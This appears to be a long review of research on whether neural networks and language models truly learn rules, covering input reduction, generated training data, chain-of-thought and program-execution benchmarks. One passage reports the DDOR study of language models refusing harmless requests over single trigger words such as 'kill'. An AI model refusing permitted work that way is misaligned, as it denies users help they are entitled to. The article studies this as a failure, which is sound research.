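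The networks had recognised more than 90 percent of the flawed programs, but the figure fell to about 60 percent or less when Suneja and colleagues counted only those whose shrunken version still contained the flaw. This tests whether the networks have learned the rule, because a program either contains the flaw or doesn't, regardless of what the network predicts. But, as with any search for failures, the drop doesn't measure how often the networks err on ordinary programs. If a network wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe programs and its errors were independent, a reduction that tried 50 safe versions would find an error 39 percent of the time. Suneja and colleagues also point out that their method tests whether a network has learned the relevant signals, but not what it has learned instead.

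Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, used delta debugging to find out why language models refuse harmless requests. In the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the smallest fragment that triggers a refusal is the word "kill". Replacing it with "terminate" gets an answer. DDOR also combines such fragments into new harmless requests, about 1,000 for each of six models. The new requests raised the average rate of needless refusals by 19 percent over existing test sets. Rewriting the fragments reduced refusals on the existing sets by 69 percent.

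This is good evidence that models sometimes react to a phrase rather than to the meaning of a request. It isn't strictly a test of rule competence, because no formal rule defines which requests a model should refuse, and DDOR uses other language models to judge whether a request is harmful. Reducing a request to a bare fragment can also cause slippage. A model might refuse "create misleading", one of the fragments DDOR found, because it isn't a complete request. Putting the fragment into new, complete requests is therefore an important check.

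In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used reduction to shorten a prompt of worked examples that taught models to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six models and two randomness settings, they removed an average of 65 percent of the characters without changing the formulas, with individual cases ranging from 38 to 87 percent. The models mostly needed the labels and the logical expressions, not the explanatory prose. To allow for randomness, the researchers repeated every successful test and treated inconsistent results as unresolved. With one repeat, a shortened prompt that works half the time still passes both tests 25 percent of the time.

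That experiment measures redundancy in a prompt, and the text it removed was unnecessary only for the two sets of requests used in the test. It doesn't show whether a model follows a rule on unusual inputs. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) likewise use reduction to shorten failing test files, by 89 percent on average, before asking a model to fix the faulty program. AutoDiDact works on inputs to conventional software and doesn't test language models.

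### From one failure to a pattern

A reduced input is a single example, so it doesn't show which of its details matter. *Abstracting Failure-Inducing Inputs* (Gopinath, Kampmann and colleagues, 2020) presents DDSet, which turns one failure into a pattern. In the paper's example, a calculator fails on 1 + ((2 * 3 / 4)). DDSet first uses the method from Perses to reduce this to an input such as ((4)). It then replaces each part of the derivation tree with randomly generated parts of the same kind. If every valid replacement still fails, DDSet treats that part as irrelevant. Here it finds that any expression can replace the 4, so the pattern is ((⟨expr⟩)), meaning any expression in double brackets.

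DDSet also changes parts of the input in combination, because parts that can be replaced one at a time might not all be replaceable together. If a failure depends on the same variable name appearing in two places, DDSet changes both names at once. Gopinath and colleagues tested DDSet on 22 bugs in language interpreters, compilers and command-line tools. On average, 86.5 percent of the inputs generated from its patterns were valid, and 99.9 percent of the valid inputs caused the failure.

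For the left-to-right heuristic, DDSet could turn (0-(0-1)) into (E-(N-1)), where E is any expression and N any digit. The final 1 must stay because the heuristic would give the correct answer if it were 0. The heuristic would also fail with any digit from 2 to 9 there, but the grammar has no symbol for "any digit except 0", so the pattern is too narrow. It is also slightly too broad, because if E is (5-(3+1)), two errors cancel and the heuristic gets the whole expression right. Such cancellations are rare enough that a hundred random replacements might easily miss them.

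DDSet requires a deterministic test. If a model failed on 90 percent of runs for every input in a pattern, the chance of a hundred failures in a row would be about 0.003 percent, so DDSet would reject a very good pattern. A tester would have to estimate a failure rate for each pattern instead. This could take many runs, since DDSet needed as many as 19,265 for a single bug even with a deterministic test. But once a tester has a pattern, they can easily generate new inputs from it and compare their failure rate with that of similar inputs outside it, such as ((E-N)-1).

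### What a tiny failure rules out

If a model reliably gets (0-(0-1)) wrong, the length of the expression can't be the cause. Failures on short whole programs, such as the five-line ones in PrEx, are also some evidence against length as the cause. But if the prompt also contains pages of formal semantics, it is long overall, and the model may have trouble finding or keeping track of the relevant rule.

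The argument also depends on the checks described above. If a model made random errors on 1 percent of runs, whatever the input, a reducer that accepted any single wrong answer would have an 87 percent chance of finding one within 200 runs on tiny expressions. A failure that disappears on fresh runs therefore shows very little. If the reduction has slipped to a different failure, the tiny input shows that the model has a problem unrelated to length, but length may still have caused the original failure.

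Even a reliable failure doesn't identify the heuristic. Several wrong procedures can give the same answer to a tiny input, and shrinking the digits to 0 makes this more likely:

| Procedure | (0-(0-1)) | (5-(3-1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 1 | 3 |
| Ignore the brackets and work from left to right | -1 | 1 |
| Report only the value of the inner bracket | -1 | 2 |
| Add the inner bracket instead of subtracting it | -1 | 7 |

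All three wrong procedures give -1 for the smallest failure, but each gives a different answer to (5-(3-1)). After shrinking an input, a tester should therefore keep its shape and try varied digits in it. The larger failures found while shrinking also help tell the procedures apart, because each comes with a wrong answer that an explanation has to fit. An explanation that fits only the smallest failure is probably wrong.

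Once a failure has shrunk to three digits, the tester can also try all 8,000 expressions of that size, which is a much harder test of an explanation than any single counterexample.

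## Models trained on generated data and tested on another distribution

Researchers who generate a model's training data know its exact distribution, so they can calculate how atypical a test input is instead of estimating it from a proxy such as perplexity. They train the model on the output of one generator, then test it on valid inputs from a generator with different settings. They can also change the training data and see whether the model's failures change too.

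### Two generators for the same puzzles

The clearest example of this design is SimpleLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Zhang and colleagues trained BERT. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It includes at least one fact about Alice and up to four if-then statements per adjective, each with one to three conditions. For example, if Alice is tender, the statements "If tender, then homely" and "If homely, then proud" imply in two steps that she is proud. No puzzle needs more than six steps, and the ordinary meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answers.

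A procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of each statement whose conditions all hold, and repeats until nothing new follows. The version of BERT whose parameters Zhang and colleagues set by hand works this way. BERT is a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and it uses a mechanism called attention to let each position in a text draw on other positions. The first layer converts the text into a list of statements, and each later layer performs one round of chaining. Attention looks up whether any statement has already established a given condition, and a short calculation checks whether all of a statement's conditions hold. The hand-built version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

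If every puzzle within the limits were equally likely, more than 99.99 percent would have 30 adjectives and 120 statements, so both of the generators choose the sizes first. One then writes random facts and statements and works out the answer. The other decides in advance which adjectives will be true of Alice and writes facts and statements to fit. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 puzzles from each, with equal numbers at every depth from zero to six steps. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent:

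| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements first | Statements first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Statements first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Statements first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, altered | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

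BERT scored 99.0 percent on the answers-first puzzles after training on that generator, so the 57.3 percent doesn't mean those puzzles are too hard for it. Losing track of long chains can't fully explain the results either, because accuracy in the fourth row is lowest at two steps and then rises. The altered generator in the last row differs from the answers-first one only in that its puzzles offer more ways to prove a conclusion, yet BERT's accuracy on them was close to chance at six steps.

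### Clues that come with the task

Puzzles with more if-then statements tend to have more "yes" answers, whichever generator produced them, because adding a statement can never stop a conclusion from following. In the statements-first data, the answer was "yes" for 49.9 percent of puzzles with 38 statements and 92.7 percent of those with 80. Extra facts also tend to make "yes" more common, while extra conditions in the statements tend to make it less common, because a statement with three conditions applies less often than a statement with one. The strength of these correlations depends on the generator.

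To test whether BERT used the number of statements, Zhang and colleagues discarded puzzles until "yes" and "no" were equally common at each number up to 80. BERT trained on the original data scored 88.3 percent on the balanced puzzles at six steps, down from 95.5 on the originals. Only part of this fall arose because the balanced puzzles are slightly harder; a model trained on them scored 94.4 percent on them and 97.0 percent on the originals. Training on balanced data also raised accuracy on the answers-first puzzles from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. BERT had therefore used the number of statements as a clue, but removing that clue closed only about a quarter of the gap.

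Removing every clue this way would be impossibly expensive. If a fraction q of the puzzles with some feature have the more common answer, balancing them leaves a fraction 2(1-q). To end up with as many puzzles as before, the researchers have to generate

k = 1/(2(1-q))

times as many. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 percent have the answer "yes", so k is about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average statement length raises q to 97.5 percent and k to 20. Restricting them further to exactly 58 statements gives 99.1 percent and a k of about 56. There is no upper limit, because a sufficiently detailed description of a puzzle determines its answer. At that point q is 1, and there are no puzzles with the other answer to balance it.

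Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to reason from data is difficult in general. Their calculation shows that clues are unavoidable in the data, but not that every network must rely on them. Forward chaining fits the training data better than any clue does, and a different network or training method might learn it.

### Remembering one bit

On a much simpler task, one kind of network found the rule every time and another kind rarely did. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained networks on strings made of pairs, each an instruction followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction w (write) stores its bit, i (ignore) comes with a bit that doesn't matter, and r (read) must come with the most recently stored bit. The string

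```
w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0
```

is valid, because the last write stored a 0. Each string in the experiment began with a write, ended with a read and contained 256 pairs. The network had to supply the bit after each r.

In the training strings, 80 percent of the instructions between the first and the last were "ignore", and the rest were split evenly between reads and writes. Liu and colleagues tested the networks on sparse strings, where 98 percent were "ignore", and dense strings, where 10 percent were. Every valid string was possible in training, but some were very rare. Late in a training string, about one read in 38,000 (0.9^100) comes more than 100 pairs after the last write. Late in a sparse string, 37 percent of reads do.

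A single-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, made no errors in any of 100 training runs and needed a twentieth of the Transformers' training examples. The Transformers seemed to learn the training distribution perfectly but made scattered errors on both sparse and dense strings. Their error rates varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seeds, and even during a single run.

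Lack of capacity can't explain the errors, since Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer Transformer can do the task. A simple heuristic doesn't explain them either. A network that looked only at the last few symbols would guess at random after a long gap and make no mistakes after a short one, but the Transformers answered correctly after most long gaps and made mistakes after some short ones.

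Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers to look for a remedy. More data from the same distribution, longer training and larger networks all helped somewhat. Stronger measures included randomly blanking out parts of the input during training and penalising attention spread over many positions. Some of these cut the errors by a factor of ten or more, but none eliminated them reliably. Training on an equal mixture of strings with 10, 90 and 98 percent "ignore" worked best by far, and in 6 of 25 runs the Transformer made no test errors. Every string in the mixture was also possible under the original training distribution, so the improvement came from making rare strings common.

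### Searching for integrals that fail

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested a public model on integration, which has a rule for combining answers: the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. Guillaume Lample and François Charton had trained the model, a Transformer, on formulas from their own generator. On new formulas from the same generator, it found a correct answer within ten attempts between 95.6 and 99.6 percent of the time. Software can check any answer by differentiating it, so the oracle works even for unusual formulas.

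The model failed on some formulas that were close to ones it could handle. It correctly integrated 26x^42, but for 88x^42 it gave 8x^43 instead of (88/43)x^43. With coefficients from 1 to 100, its first answer was wrong for 45.5 percent of formulas of the form kx^42, but it made no mistakes on kx. In a large sample of the training data, 99.4 percent of the positive whole numbers fell in the same range, so these coefficients were not unusual.

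The model did even worse on sums. It integrated x^209 and x^764 correctly, but for x^209 + x^764 it gave x^205/205. When the terms were powers of x that it could integrate separately, its first answer was wrong for 84.9 percent of sums of two and 99.8 percent of sums of four. Many of those exponents were rare in training, which may explain part of the difficulty. But Welleck and colleagues also tested sums of ordinary held-out formulas that the model had solved, choosing short ones so that the sums stayed within the training lengths. The model still failed on 15.0 percent of sums of two and 79.2 percent of sums of four.

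An automated search found stranger failures. It started from a few formulas, altered their trees in ways that kept them valid, and kept the ones the model got wrong. It then picked a varied selection of these to alter in the next round. One failure it found was the constant -104, whose integral is simply -104x. The model answered

x^2 + 2x - (x + 25)^2,

which simplifies to -48x - 625. The search also found formulas whose integrals need functions that never appear in the training data. Those show what the training left out, but they aren't evidence that the model misapplied a rule it had a chance to learn.

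A model can also fail because the software that searches for its most probable answers misses a correct one. Welleck and colleagues checked for this by examining the 500 most probable answers to some simple problems. When none of the 500 was correct, the model had assigned its top answer a probability of 94 percent on average, and the 500 together accounted for more than 99 percent. A more thorough search could therefore only have found answers to which the model assigned very low probabilities.

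### Maps learned from directions

A model can predict the next step almost perfectly even if it has learned very little about the system it describes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until each column holds 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A model that chose columns at random, without tracking earlier moves, would still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

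Their own tests use longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different positions, and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that tell those positions apart. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent.

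Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using three training sets: shortest routes between pairs of intersections, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. All three models chose a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's turn with the legal turn the model had assigned the lowest probability, always leaving a way to the destination.

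| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (share of correct continuations found) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The random-walk model had a larger network than the shortest-route model and about 30 times as many training routes. But the traffic model had the same large network and a third as many routes as the random-walk model, and it did no better than the shortest-route model. The random-walk model therefore probably did better because its routes were more varied, rather than because it had more training. Unlike shortest routes, random walks contain many wrong turns, from which a model can learn how to recover.

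Even the random-walk model had not learned the map exactly. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a street map from its routes, they got streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on tournament games did badly on both measures and failed at the first detour, while a model trained on synthetic games did well on both and kept playing almost perfectly despite detours. The scores depend on the 1 percent threshold, which they varied to check its effect. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a test that doesn't need one.

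### Reasoning in written steps

All of these models had to answer or choose the next symbol directly. Many language models now write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain of thought. This should make an unfamiliar combination of steps easier if each step is familiar. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying the second operation twice turns CAKE into AKEC and then KECA.

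Models were trained from scratch to write the intermediate string and then the answer. They got everything right on combinations from training. When the training data contained three of the four possible pairs of operations and the test used the fourth, which was the second operation twice, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string, but only 0.01 percent of their final answers were correct.

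In another condition, the models learned to apply the two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. This time every final answer was correct, but every intermediate string was wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that repeated its trained routine would make exactly these errors. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four.

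Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution. They support this with a mathematical bound. With B the largest possible loss and Δ the distance between the two distributions, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that never overlap, it says

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data.

This limits how badly a model can do, but doesn't imply that it will do badly. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is higher than the largest possible loss, so even a perfect score would be consistent with it. The evidence for the mirage therefore comes from the experiments.

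In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Goedecke objects that these experiments don't test reasoning, because real reasoning models consider alternatives and change direction, while shifting letters is a fixed computation with no choices to make. That is a fair criticism of the paper's title, but rule competence is about fixed computations, so the failures are still evidence against it. Goedecke also argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to be informative. The current version of the paper addresses this with models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the task. All showed similar patterns. His third objection is that people also reason badly outside familiar territory, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test any people. Without that comparison, the experiments can't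 show whether the models reason worse than people do, but they can still show whether the models follow the rule.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on five operations such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. After training on chains of three and five operations, the model got 90.4 percent of nine-operation chains right when it wrote out its steps, and 5.7 percent when it didn't. When one of the operations had appeared only by itself in training, the model got between 67 and 87 percent of nine-operation chains right, depending on the operation.

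Liang and colleagues explain this by proving that the error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps. A model that has learned each step well can therefore carry out a new chain, as long as its written text contains everything needed for the next step. When they removed the list of remaining operations and the current input from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85 to 68 percent. The method was still not exact, since a score of 90.4 percent over nine steps corresponds to about one error in every 90 steps.

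Pretraining can't fully explain why Liang and colleagues' model succeeded where Zhao and colleagues' models failed, because two of the failing models were also pretrained. Variety in the training data may matter more. A network trained on only three pairs of operations can memorise three routines, but five operations in chains of three or more allow at least 125 combinations, which favours learning the separate steps. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that the failure was quickly repaired when examples with the new combination made up only about 0.015 percent of the fine-tuning data. Neither team varied the number of combinations while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation hasn't been tested directly.

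Written steps helped less in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), whose synthetic task requires a model to work out values across a graph. Models trained on written steps solved larger graphs than models trained on answers alone, but they still had trouble generalising.

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) also uses the word "mirage", but makes a broader argument. It argues from complexity theory that such a Transformer cannot compute some rules for combining parts. A model may match such a rule on every input in a benchmark, but it must fail on infinitely many more complex inputs, so no benchmark score can show that it learned the rule. If the argument is right, such a Transformer cannot follow these rules on inputs of unlimited size. It could still have rule competence, which requires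 correct behaviour only within stated limits and which the hand-built BERT shows a Transformer can achieve.

### Small models that keep to the rule

The LSTM's perfect runs show that training can produce a network that follows a rule on very atypical inputs. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, investigated whether the goal of training makes the difference. Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting its data well. Under the minimum description length principle, training minimises

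(length of the network's description) + (length of the data, encoded using the network's predictions).

A network that memorises accidental patterns in its training data encodes that data in less space, but the network itself needs a longer description. The method also penalises overly precise parameters. For example, 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, has a longer description than 1/10, even though it is the smaller number.

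Abudy and colleagues used small recurrent networks and six formal languages, including matched brackets and nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)). For each language, they started with a network that predicted every symbol with exactly the right probability and let an evolutionary search alter it. Under the description-length goal, the selected networks came within 2 percent of the best possible test score on all six languages, and within half a percent on four. With no penalty except a cap on network size, the gap was 7 percent on nested sums and 39 percent on a small fragment of English.

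These results show that the description-length goal keeps a correct network correct, but not that training would find one from a random start. Abudy and colleagues do cite earlier work in which networks trained this way learned several formal languages perfectly but failed on one with two kinds of brackets. The method also can't use gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains nearly all large models. When Abudy and colleagues applied gradient descent with the ordinary goals to perfect networks for three of the languages, the networks got worse. For the hand-built BERT too, correct parameters may exist, but ordinary training might move away from them even if it started there.

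In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained a small Transformer called BabyBERTa from scratch on a word-order rule. Each sentence had three invented words followed by the same words with the first two swapped (ABC BAC), except for a controlled share of exceptions with a different order. The test used words absent from the training sentences, and the model had to assign a higher probability to the trained order than to one it had never seen.

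The linguist Charles Yang's tolerance principle predicts that a learner will generalise a rule completely if at most N/ln N of its N examples are exceptions, and otherwise not at all. With 16 examples, the limit is 5.77. In an earlier experiment, 14-month-old infants learned such a rule with five exceptions out of 16 but not with six. BabyBERTa, a small Transformer, extended the order to new words, often with high accuracy, but it needed thousands of sentences. Its accuracy declined gradually as exceptions became more common, with no significant jump at the predicted limit. The experiment shows that the model can apply a pattern to new words, but not that it learns the rule exactly. The model also only had to prefer the right order to a wrong one, which is easier than producing it.

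*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), by Anna Mészáros and colleagues, reports a harder test, using a Transformer with 270 million parameters trained to play chess. The model consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike those in its training data. It adapted less well to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and played worse there than programs that search ahead. Its legal moves in unfamiliar positions are good evidence that it learned how the pieces move, since a heuristic based on common positions should fail in strange ones. But Vafa and colleagues criticise single-step tests of this kind, and choosing a legal next move doesn't show that a model could keep track of the board from a list of moves alone.

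### From small models to large ones

Small models are most useful for showing the limits of test scores. BERT scored above 95 percent on a distribution that included every possible puzzle and still hadn't learned to solve them. It would be unsafe to infer from a high score that a model of any size had learned the rules. Small models also let researchers test a cause by changing it, as when Liu and colleagues made rare strings common or Vafa and colleagues replaced shortest routes with random walks.

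These studies can't show that a large pretrained model fails, let alone how often. BERT's task training data came from one or two generators, while a large model is trained on arithmetic, logic and code in many forms. More varied training data usually helped in these studies, and the tests on Compositional Freebase Questions became harder as the combinations in the training and test data diverged. Both findings are a reason to expect large models to do better. However, people mostly write the sums and programs they need, so a large collection of human text may resemble the taxi routes more than the random walks.

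Two of the teams looked for similar problems in the pretrained models of their time. Liu and colleagues gave models with around 10 billion parameters a flip-flop task in ordinary language, with worked examples in the prompt. The models could do the task but made rare errors, which became more frequent as the text grew longer. Vafa and colleagues gave models seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Such faults therefore also occurred in larger models, but those models are long out of date.

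Researchers who fine-tune a pretrained model know the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data, which makes a success ambiguous. Qwen3-4B may have succeeded partly because reversing a list and removing duplicates are common programming exercises. A failure after fine-tuning is ambiguous too, since intensive training on a few routines can make a model repeat them even if it could do better without that training. Zhao and colleagues report that their pretrained models gave random answers before fine-tuning, but a model can't show that it can apply an operation unless someone tells it what the operation's symbol means.

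## Models executing generated programs under supplied rules

A prompt can define every symbol, so a tester can examine a large pretrained model without knowing its training data. PLSemanticsBench does this with whole programs, using operator swap and symbol replacement to test whether the model follows the supplied meanings.

### One language, two sets of rules

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the semantics of C*, the benchmark's simplified version of C, in two styles. Small-step operational semantics takes 78 rules, each covering one small step of a calculation. For a + b, it has one rule for working on the left operand, one for working on the right operand once the left is a number, and one for adding the two numbers. The other style, named K after its software framework, takes 36 rules. It needs only one for addition because the framework handles the operands. Both sets cover cases that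 C leaves undefined. For example, a newly declared variable starts at 0, so the square-root program that never initializes one of its variables is valid in C*.

The programs come from three sources. Thimmaiah and colleagues adapted 162 by hand from published C++ solutions to coding problems, replacing meaningful variable names with random strings. They used Qwen2.5 32B, a model from 2024, to translate another 165 from competition entries, and generated 165 more with their grammar-based fuzzer. The median score for how much a program's values depend on earlier assignments is 12 for the human-written programs, 48 for the translated ones and about 6,000 for the fuzzed ones.

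The operator swap exchanges + with -, * with /, < with >, <= with >=, == with !=, and "and" with "or". Assignment, the remainder operator %, and keywords such as "while" and "break" keep their meanings. Here is one of the human-written programs, slightly shortened:

```
i = 3; r = 8; sum = 0;
while (i <= r) {
  if ((i % 2) == 0) { sum = (sum + i); } else { };
  i = (i + 1);
};
```

Under the usual meanings, the program adds the even numbers from 3 to 8 and gets 18. Under the swap, <= means "greater than or equal to". Since 3 is less than 8, the loop never starts and the sum stays at 0. A model that answers 18 has not applied the supplied rules.

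Thimmaiah and colleagues write that programs "remain syntactically identical" under the swap, but a caption in their paper refers to a transformed program. If they rewrote the operators so that the program still added the even numbers, the correct answer would be 18, and a model that read the operators in the usual way would answer 0. With or without this rewriting, the supplied and usual meanings of the operators give different answers, and the program keeps its length and structure.

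A model might fail because it can't read the notation. To check this, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with five options. In some, the models had to pick the rule that matched an English description, and in others, the description that matched a rule. The wrong options came from closely related rules where possible. Most models answered almost perfectly, including under the swap and the symbol replacement. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, scored only 80 to 90 percent when choosing small-step rules. Qwen2.5 14B always mistook the rule for evaluating the right operand of % for the rule that computes the remainder. So most models could recognise a rule under which + subtracts, though picking it from five options is much easier than applying it throughout a program.

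### Final values

In the main task, the model gives the final value of every variable, and an answer counts as correct only if all the values are right. The table shows the percentage of programs that each of five models got right with the K rules and with no rules. Llama 3.3 70B is from late 2024 and the others are from 2025. DS-Qwen 32B is a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason in writing before it answers.

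| Model | Programs | No rules | Usual meanings | Operator swap | Symbol replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | Human-written | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DS-Qwen 32B | Human-written | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | Human-written | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | Human-written | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human-written | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | Model-translated | 94 | 96 | 76 | 86 |
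| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model-translated | 91 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5-mini | Fuzzer-generated | 57 | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fuzzer-generated | 73 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

A high score under the usual meanings is little evidence that a model used the rules, because these models did nearly as well without them. Adding the rules raised DS-Qwen 32B's score on the human-written programs by 9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7, but slightly lowered both models' scores on the fuzzed programs. When Qwen2.5 32B had to answer without reasoning first, adding the K rules to the prompt lowered its score from 50 to 29 percent.

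Written reasoning raised Llama's score under the usual meanings from 29 to 75 percent, but under the swap Llama scored 4 percent without reasoning and 3 percent with it. This is consistent with Llama keeping the usual meanings throughout, and it seems to have used the extra steps to apply those wrong rules more carefully. A tester could confirm this by checking whether its wrong answers are the values the programs would have in ordinary C.

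The style of the rules also mattered. On the same programs and with the same swapped meanings, QwQ 32B scored 71 percent with the K rules but 7 percent with the small-step rules. It could override the familiar meaning of + in some circumstances, so the 7 percent doesn't show a general inability to do so. OpenAI's o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, scoring 63 percent compared with 41 percent with the K rules. The ranking of the two models therefore reversed between styles, so testing with only one style would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

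Scoring whole programs gives no credit for partly correct answers. Under the usual meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69 percent of the fuzzed programs completely right, but it got an average of 94 percent of the variables in each program right. When the meanings were swapped, these figures fell to 26 and 53 percent, so the swap did much more than introduce one wrong variable into otherwise correct answers.

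### The pull of familiar meanings

Redefined words show the same effect as redefined operators. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models prompts that define "doctor" as "forest", then measured how strongly they preferred "forest" to "hospital" as its meaning. A control prompt replaced "doctor" with a word that has weak associations. The familiar association interfered, on average, in all 11 models. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, it interfered more when the model's initial preference for it was stronger. The exception was redefining a word as its opposite, the kind most like exchanging + and -.

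*When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports a case in which a prompt redefined a Boolean operator. In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A' means "not A". The prompt redefined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A'B. Under the new definition the expression is always true, because it includes both A and A' as alternatives. Models from the GPT and Gemini families answered B, which is correct only under the usual definition.

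A model could reasonably read a strange definition as a mistake in the question. The PLSemanticsBench prompt makes this reading less reasonable by telling the model to use only the supplied rules and to assume they are all correct.

### Choosing rules and writing out every step

The final values don't show how a model reached them, so Thimmaiah and colleagues added two tasks that ask for the rules themselves. In one, the model sees a single statement and the current values of the variables, and has to list the rules that apply, in order. For example, suppose n is 100 and the statement is a loop that runs while n <= 0. Under the small-step semantics, the answer is six rules long:

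1. Set up the loop.
2. Start evaluating its condition.
3. Work on the left side of <=.
4. Look up n.
5. Find the comparison false.
6. Leave the loop.

The swap lowered scores less on this task. With the K rules, DS-Qwen 32B fell 13 points, from 79 to 66 percent, compared with a 72-point drop on final values. With the small-step rules, no model lost more than 9 points and several lost none. Thimmaiah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most models fail this task under the swap because they rely on familiar meanings. The small-step scores don't support this well. Many models already scored below 50 percent under the usual meanings, so the swap can't be their main difficulty. The task may also be less sensitive to the swap, because a model can often find the rule for + by looking for the symbol, without working out whether the rule adds or subtracts.

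In the other task, the model writes out the full execution of a human-written program, including every rule applied and every intermediate value. Only four of the eleven models got any program completely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32 percent under the small-step rules, 35 percent under the swap, and 35 percent under the symbol replacement. With K, it scored 25 percent in all three conditions. If errors were independent, a score of 35 percent on 20-step executions, the median length for these programs, would correspond to getting each step right about 95 percent of the time.

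Gemini gave the correct final values for at least 98 percent of the same programs under the small-step rules, so it can reach the right answer without being able to write out an exact record of the rules. Its traces were no worse under the swap, so familiar meanings can't explain why most of them contained errors. The low trace scores are evidence about long, exact record-keeping, but they don't show that Gemini's answers depart from the rules, which is what matters for rule competence.

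### Finding the broken rule

Marinov and colleagues designed PrEx to require only a verdict and a rule number, in case long outputs were causing some of the failures. They used 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench, each with five faulty copies. Each copy contains a "break" outside any loop, a "continue" outside any loop, a division by zero, a remainder on division by zero, or a variable that the program never declares. Valid programs and the five kinds of faulty ones are equally common, so random guessing scores about 17 percent.

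They tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and ran seven of them both with and without written reasoning. On human-written programs with the usual meanings and the K rules, DS-Qwen 32B scored 99 percent. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Mistral's Ministral 3 14B matched it when they reasoned in writing. Scores fell on the fuzzed programs, to 89 percent for DS-Qwen 32B and 73 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B with written reasoning dropped the most, from 78 percent on human-written programs to 23 percent on fuzzed ones under the symbol replacement.

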